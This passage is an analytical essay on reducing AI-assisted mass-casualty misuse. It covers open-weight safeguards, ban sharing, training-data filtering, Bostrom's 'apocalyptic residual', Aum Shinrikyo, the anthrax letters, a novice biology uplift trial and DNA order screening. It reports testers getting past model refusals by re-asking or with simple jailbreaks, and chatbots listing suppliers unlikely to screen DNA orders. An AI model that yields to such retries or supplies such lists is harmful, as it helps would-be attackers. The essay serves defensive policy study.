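Open-weight models make it difficult for safeguards to cover everyone, because people who download these models can often remove the safeguards. Sometimes they don't need to. When AISI tested DeepSeek V4-Pro, the model occasionally refused a hacking task, and the testers got past the refusals by asking a few more times.

Baptista and Chen report that Z.ai added systems to screen risky requests to GLM-5.3 and monitor the model's work, and trained it to reject malicious tasks. Fasano and colleagues still got past its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time with simple techniques, none of which worked on the protected Claude models. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and ran these tests itself, but AISI's experience with other open-weight models is consistent with the results. A standard that only required developers to include safeguards would therefore achieve little.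 It would have to specify how resistant the model must remain after someone has tried to remove them.

A standard could also call for releasing models to defenders first. In August, Z.ai gave GLM-5.3 only to selected security partners in controlled environments, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). If every developer gave defenders a few months with a model before publishing its weights, defenders would have fixed some of the weaknesses it can find by the time attackers got it. This would help against hacking but would do nothing about shootings.

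### Sharing warnings between companies

Companies can also warn one another about people they have caught. After closing accounts linked to hacking groups, OpenAI gave industry partners "indicators", technical details that can help identify the same people elsewhere. OpenAI also says that Anthropic's published account of one propaganda operation allowed it to link that operation to people it had banned the year before. OpenAI and Meta each shared information about scammers that led to further investigations. These examples show that sharing can work, but they don't show how often it does.

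Indicators such as email addresses are most useful against people who have attacked before. For example, OpenAI found that someone had registered a ChatGPT account with an email address that had reportedly also been used to send phishing messages. A first-time attacker has no such history, although a careless one may well use the same address to sign up for several chatbots.

The main difficulty is deciding whom to include. Companies could share a list of only those users whom human reviewers already consider dangerous, instead of pooling everyone's conversations. In the earlier example of a billion users, careful reviewers ended up with 81 people who were planning attacks and 100 who were not. If companies banned everyone on the list, those 100 would lose access to every major chatbot because of one company's mistake. It would be fairer to have a human review each listed account, and to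 delete each entry after a fixed time unless something new had happened.

Sharing information about banned users between companies would not have solved the problem in Tumbler Ridge, where OpenAI failed to recognise a user it had banned itself. Companies that cannot recognise their own banned users when they return will also struggle to recognise users banned by other companies.

### Models that never learned the dangerous material

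Shared warnings and refusals do little to prevent misuse of a model that someone runs at home. A developer could instead remove dangerous material from the training data so that the model never learns it. As with the gas supply, this removes the danger itself, so people who download the model cannot bring the danger back just by switching off refusals.

Attackers may be able to restore knowledge that was filtered out of a model's training data by training the model further or giving it the missing documents to read. How well filtering works therefore depends on how hard the material is to find and how much skill it takes to use. A fair test would give one team a filtered model and another an ordinary one, let both use the internet and the same budget for extra training, and compare how far each got. Only asking the filtered model questions would make filtering look more effective than it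 is. AISI lists changes to training as one way to reduce the risks of open-weight models, but cautions that no current approach guarantees safety.

Filtering, like a classifier, works much better on a narrow subject such as nerve agents than on the everyday questions someone planning a shooting might ask. Hacking knowledge is also hard to remove, because it draws on the same understanding of software that programmers and defenders need.

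Filtering also cannot change models that people have already downloaded. Even if every developer began filtering its training data tomorrow, an attacker could still use an older model that had learned the material. Filtering would therefore protect only against abilities that today's open-weight models don't already have.

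## Is determination enough to cause mass casualties with AI's help?

For most kinds of misuse, a safeguard that stops 99 out of 100 attackers is nearly as good as one that stops them all. If 100 people plan shootings that would each kill five, stopping 99 of them leaves five deaths. But if 100 people could each start an epidemic that kills 10,000, stopping 99 still leaves 10,000 deaths. The remaining attacker is probably someone undeterred by warnings, delays or the threat of prison.

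This is one reason AI developers worry so much about biology. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called it "by far the area I'm most worried about" because it could do so much damage and is so hard to defend against, according to The Star's *AI bots told scientists how to make biological weapons* (2026).

### People whom nothing deters

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the term "apocalyptic residual" for people who would help to destroy civilisation even if they suffered greatly for it. They might act out of hatred, revenge, delusion or a wish to see what would happen. He thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to this group, which would mean more than about 8,000 people worldwide. He argues that if anyone could destroy a city with everyday materials, deterrence would fail even if every perpetrator were certain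 to get caught.

Bostrom also doubts that making the group smaller would help much. Nobody knows in advance how many willing people a catastrophe would require. One might be enough if a single attack could kill billions, but it might take hundreds if each could destroy only one city. Bostrom treats each order of magnitude for this number as about equally likely. Halving the group shrinks it by about 0.3 of an order of magnitude, which lowers the chance of catastrophe by about 10 percentage points if the possibilities span three orders of magnitude, or 5 if they span six. This fits his rough estimate of a 5% or 10% reduction.

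The argument depends heavily on how easy the attack is. The earlier formula for repeated tries also gives the chance that at least one of many attackers succeeds (the numbers are invented):

| People who try | Chance that each succeeds | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | Over 99.9% |
| 500 | 1% | 99.3% |
| 1,000 | 0.01% | 9.5% |
| 500 | 0.01% | 4.9% |

Halving the number of attackers barely reduces the risk when the attack is fairly easy, but nearly halves it when the attack is very hard. The case for deradicalisation, which the astronomer Milan Ćirković proposes in a reply to Bostrom, is therefore stronger when the attack is very hard. In either case, though, making the attack a hundred times harder reduces the risk far more than halving the number of attackers.

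The main objection to the argument is that few people have the intent, skill and persistence required. Suppose each of the 8,000 willing people has a one in 10,000 chance of having the necessary skill, and one in ten of those with the skill would keep trying for years. The expected number of people with all three qualities is then 0.08. If AI raised the chance of having the skill to one in 100, the expected number would be eight. This calculation assumes the three qualities are unrelated, which may be wrong, since a violent group can recruit scientists and a scientist can develop a grievance.

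Bostrom says it is an open question whether his hypothesis is true. He also accepts that a weapon five semi-skilled people could make in a year might not threaten civilisation, unless a single use could kill billions. His most general remedy is surveillance intense enough to catch anyone who begins to prepare an attack. In his most extreme example, everybody wears a tag with cameras and microphones, and he thinks this could cost less than 1% of world GDP. He says almost nothing about the drawbacks. Such a system would have the same trouble with false alarms as chatbot monitoring, and it would also watch people in their homes. It would be worth considering only if mass killing had become easy, but the few people who have tried it found it hard.

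### A cult with money and scientists

Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult with about 10,000 domestic members by 1995, ran the most extensive known biological weapons programme outside a government. Its leader, Shoko Asahara, wanted to hasten the apocalypse. Bleek writes in *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* that the cult was willing to spend millions of dollars on unconventional weapons. The head of its biological programme had done doctoral studies in virology, and another senior member was a medical doctor.

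Between 1990 and 1993 the cult repeatedly tried to spread biological agents in and around Tokyo, including near an airport and the parliament. Apparently nobody became ill, not even the members who accidentally exposed themselves. Asahara decided that American warnings about bioterrorism were a trick to make groups like his waste their time.

*Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and colleagues, 2012) draws on accounts from key insiders to explain what went wrong for the cult. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, stressed the lack of practical experience, saying "You need to have a hands-on feel" for growing bacteria (CNAS, *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat*, 2011). The cult's chief biologist knew viruses better than bacteria. Senior members also exaggerated their progress to please Asahara, the cult's leader.

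Bleek thinks the cult probably never had a dangerous strain, and that several other problems would have stopped it even if it had. Solving only one of these problems, with or without a chatbot's help, would therefore probably not have been enough.

The cult was willing to kill strangers, but it still tried to avoid being stopped. It avoided legitimate suppliers of bacteria, presumably for fear of being traced, and so had to rely on worse sources. In 1990 police arrested three leaders over a fraudulent land purchase. The police knew nothing about the weapons, but the cult expected a raid and dismantled its laboratories. Danzig's team called the police "remarkably lax", yet found that occasional police interventions made the cult shelve its weapons programmes several times.

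The cult kept trying after repeated failures. It turned to chemical weapons and released the nerve agent sarin in Matsumoto in 1994 and on the Tokyo subway in 1995, killing 20 people and making thousands ill. Danzig said that a trained person can follow a recipe for a chemical weapon, whereas growing bacteria takes practice. If so, a chatbot may be more useful for chemical weapons than for biological ones, since it can supply a recipe but can't replace practice.

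Aum is only one case, and it was a strange group that also researched earthquake machines. Bleek attributes its failure as much to bungling as to the difficulty of the task, and warns that a later group might be more competent.

### An expert with a laboratory

Five people died and 17 fell ill after someone posted letters containing anthrax to two US senators and several news organisations in September and October 2001. The Justice Department concluded that Bruce Ivins, who researched anthrax vaccines at an army laboratory, had acted alone. He killed himself in July 2008, before prosecutors could charge him, so the case never went to trial.

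The Justice Department's *Amerithrax Investigative Summary* (2010) states that investigators "conclusively" traced the anthrax to a batch that Ivins had made. *Science Alone Does Not Establish Source of Anthrax Used in 2001 Mailings* (2011), from the National Academies, reports an expert panel's finding that the genetic evidence was consistent with this but did not rule out other sources, so "conclusively" was too strong. The panel did not consider whether Ivins was guilty, and the department's case also relied on other evidence, such as his unexplained late nights alone in the laboratory before each mailing.

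If the official account is right, Ivins had the practical skill and material that Aum lacked. The Justice Department describes him as one of very few anthrax researchers in the country who could have produced such pure spores. He would not have needed a chatbot, and he would presumably have qualified for the AI access now offered to verified biologists. His employer had better chances to stop him than an AI developer would have had. In court papers, one of his therapists described homicidal threats and plans dating back to graduate school, which closer screening might have uncovered. A rule against working alone with dangerous material would also have made it harder for him to work those late nights by himself.

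Ivins's alleged motive may help explain why an expert killed five people rather than thousands. His vaccine programme was failing, and the attacks revived it. That required fear more than deaths, and the first letters told their readers to take penicillin. This explanation is a guess, since the advice could also have been part of the disguise. But Ivins allegedly took great care to hide his identity, which suggests that he could have been deterred.

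### Lone actors and unconventional weapons

Most lone actors have neither Aum's money nor Ivins's laboratory. START, a terrorism research consortium, examined 458 events from 1990 to 2011 in which people outside governments pursued or used chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Lone actors and small independent cells made up 14% of the perpetrators. Lauren Pinson, who led the analysis, said such actors "hardly demonstrate the behavior of the super-empowered individual of our nightmares", according to START's *CBRN terrorism by non-state actors*.

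About 51% of the events involving lone actors and cells led to an actual attack, compared with 42% for organisations, but this does not show that working alone is an advantage. If lone actors and cells also account for about 14% of the events, the difference could easily be due to chance (z is about 1.3). An abandoned plot is also less likely to become known when only one person was involved, which would make lone actors look more successful than they are.

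In *An Army of One*, Ackerman and Pinson (2014) found that lone actors' plots and attacks were cruder, smaller and less frequent than those of organisations, and that lone actors seemed to match their ambitions to their abilities. This is reassuring only while their abilities stay the same. If people attempt what they think they can manage, a tool that makes them more capable, or just more confident, could also make them more ambitious. Ackerman and Pinson (2013) had already warned in *Gauging the Threat* that easier technology could make lone attackers the biggest threat.

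Physical access also limits determined attackers. As *Lone Wolf Terrorism and Weapons of Mass Destruction* (Ellis, 2014) points out, lone actors normally cannot get military weapons, so they may turn to similar materials in less secure places. A chatbot cannot supply those materials, but it might help someone use them.

### A laboratory trial with novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) provides the best public evidence on whether AI can make up for missing laboratory skills. In the trial, 153 people with little laboratory experience had eight weeks to work through tasks that together model how to produce a virus. Half, chosen at random, could use only the internet, while the rest could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models ran without safety classifiers, so the trial measured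 how much they could help, not how well safeguards work.

| Outcome | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) |
| Grew cells successfully | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Grew cells successfully, among regular attenders | 79.7% | 62.5% |

The two groups did not differ significantly in completing the core tasks, but the trial was too small to rule out a large effect. Hong and colleagues had expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to finish. Because so few people finished, the result is compatible with AI making completion 76% less likely or 2.6 times as likely.

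Other results suggest a modest benefit. The AI group did better at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that Hong and colleagues tracked, and learned to grow cells about six days sooner. But the models often gave wrong answers about genetic sequences and materials, and novices may not have recognised these mistakes. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because manual skills are easier to learn by watching someone do them.

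Modest help with each step could still improve the odds of completing a long project. Hong and colleagues estimate that AI makes success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, though the plausible range is 0.7 to 2.6. If a plan has five independent steps, each with a 50% chance of success, the whole plan has a 3% chance. Removing one step would raise this to only 6%, but improving every step from 50% to 70% would raise it to 17%.

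The trial showed no clear sign of this compounding. Hong and colleagues' estimate for the three core tasks together was about 1.3, no higher than their estimate for a typical task. The steps may not be independent, since someone with steady hands is probably better at several of them.

Participants in the trial had a fully equipped laboratory and did not need to obtain materials secretly or combine the tasks into one project, so their work was in some ways easier than a real attacker's. But the time limit of 156 hours and the inability to study at home made it harder, whereas Aum kept trying for years.

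The trial also provides little evidence about people with some training. Aum's chief biologist, for example, might have been better than a novice at asking the right questions and spotting wrong answers. A more useful trial would give partly trained people a current model and much more time.

### What older models cannot show about current ones

The trial ended in August 2025, and participants had GPT-5 for only its last two weeks. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results to estimate the worst that the most advanced models could do. A newer model that makes fewer mistakes about sequences and materials would remove one of the participants' main problems, but it would not by itself remove the need for practice.

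More recent assessments are more concerning. In its September 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic treats the model as having reached the lower of its two risk thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, which covers existing weapons. In November, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher threshold, which covers novel weapons. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed, but doubted that such tests would predict a sudden jump in ability.

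These thresholds help a company decide how to protect a model, but they do not measure how many people would succeed in a laboratory. A model can do very well on written tests without being much help there. Ynetnews' *AI chatbots showed scientists how to make biological weapons, NYT reports* describes a study in which ChatGPT beat most expert virologists on difficult questions about laboratory procedures. The models in Hong and colleagues' trial had also scored well on such tests, yet most of their users failed to finish. The trial is therefore a good reason to distrust test scores as a measure of danger, though it gives little reason to think that current models are safe.

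### Hundreds of questions about poisons and biological weapons

In July 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that hundreds of users around the world had asked ChatGPT how to make poisons and biological weapons (Pearl, 2026, *Report Says 'Hundreds' of Users Asked ChatGPT About Bioweapons and Poisons*). OpenAI told the Journal that most of the questions concerned poisons. Experts on biology and terrorism later reviewed the exchanges and judged some of the answers deadly accurate.

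The timing makes the report more worrying. In summer 2025 OpenAI rated GPT-5 high-risk because it could help people with little education create biological hazards, according to The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes*. OpenAI lowered the rating that autumn, even though employees had kept finding problematic answers after the release. Executives also reportedly told staff that the models should not refuse too often, because refusals would block health researchers. That concern is reasonable but does not justify giving a stranger instructions for a poison.

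OpenAI told the Journal that it designs its models to decline harmful requests and tests them before release, and that it can identify and disrupt attempts to obtain harmful biological information. It banned the users but did not report them to the authorities, which the law did not require. The company says it refers such cases to the police when it sees a credible real-world danger.

Hundreds of users is a tiny share of ChatGPT's total. If 500 out of a billion users asked, that is one in two million. Many of them were probably curious or writing fiction, and a careful attacker might have avoided ChatGPT or disguised the questions, so the low share does not show that Bostrom overestimated the number of people whom nothing deters.

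The report also does not show that any of these people could have carried out an attack. Pearl thinks reliable books are probably still more dangerous than chatbots, and the novices' preference for YouTube is some evidence for this. But killing one person with poison does not require the skills needed to start an epidemic, so the trial offers little reassurance about most of these questions.

### Controls on materials

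Someone who wants to make a virus from its genetic sequence needs DNA as well as instructions. Many companies that make DNA to order compare each order with known dangerous sequences before filling it. A buyer who fails this check does not get the DNA, however strong their motive. Unlike an AI model's refusal, the check also works against people who got their instructions from a book or from an open-weight model run at home.

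Retrying a DNA order is harder than asking a chatbot again, because each attempt takes money, time and a delivery address, and leaves a record. Suppose a dangerous order has a 1% chance of passing, and each failed order has a 50% chance of leading the authorities to the buyer before the next attempt. By the earlier formula for bans, the buyer has only a 2% chance of ever getting the DNA, compared with 17% for a chatbot user who has the same chance per try but only a 5% chance of a ban after each failure.

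This advantage largely disappears if some suppliers do not screen orders. If one supplier in ten does not, a buyer who chooses at random has about a 20% chance of success, and a buyer who knows which one to choose is almost certain to succeed. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists describes an exercise in which chatbots listed companies as unlikely to screen orders. AI developers should therefore also train models to refuse to name such companies, but it would be better if every company screened its orders.

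Screening systems can also miss dangerous orders. Ynetnews reports on research in *Science* in which AI tools generated thousands of variants of dangerous sequences, and some screening systems failed to detect some of them. The researchers also proposed fixes. Suppliers will have to keep updating their systems, much as AI companies keep patching jailbreaks.

Bostrom suggests a stricter arrangement in which a few closely monitored providers make DNA for everyone and nobody can simply buy a machine that makes it. This would leave fewer gaps, but honest scientists would depend on a handful of companies, and a mistaken rejection could delay their work for weeks.

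Screening DNA orders would not have stopped Aum or the anthrax letters, because neither depended on made-to-order DNA. It would not stop most poisoners either. Stopping them requires controls on chemicals, while protecting against insiders requires checks on laboratory staff and on what they do with dangerous material.

Medical care can reduce the harm when all of these controls fail. After the anthrax letters, about 10,000 people at risk took antibiotics as a precaution. Doctors could protect them without knowing who had sent the letters, which investigators took about seven years to decide.
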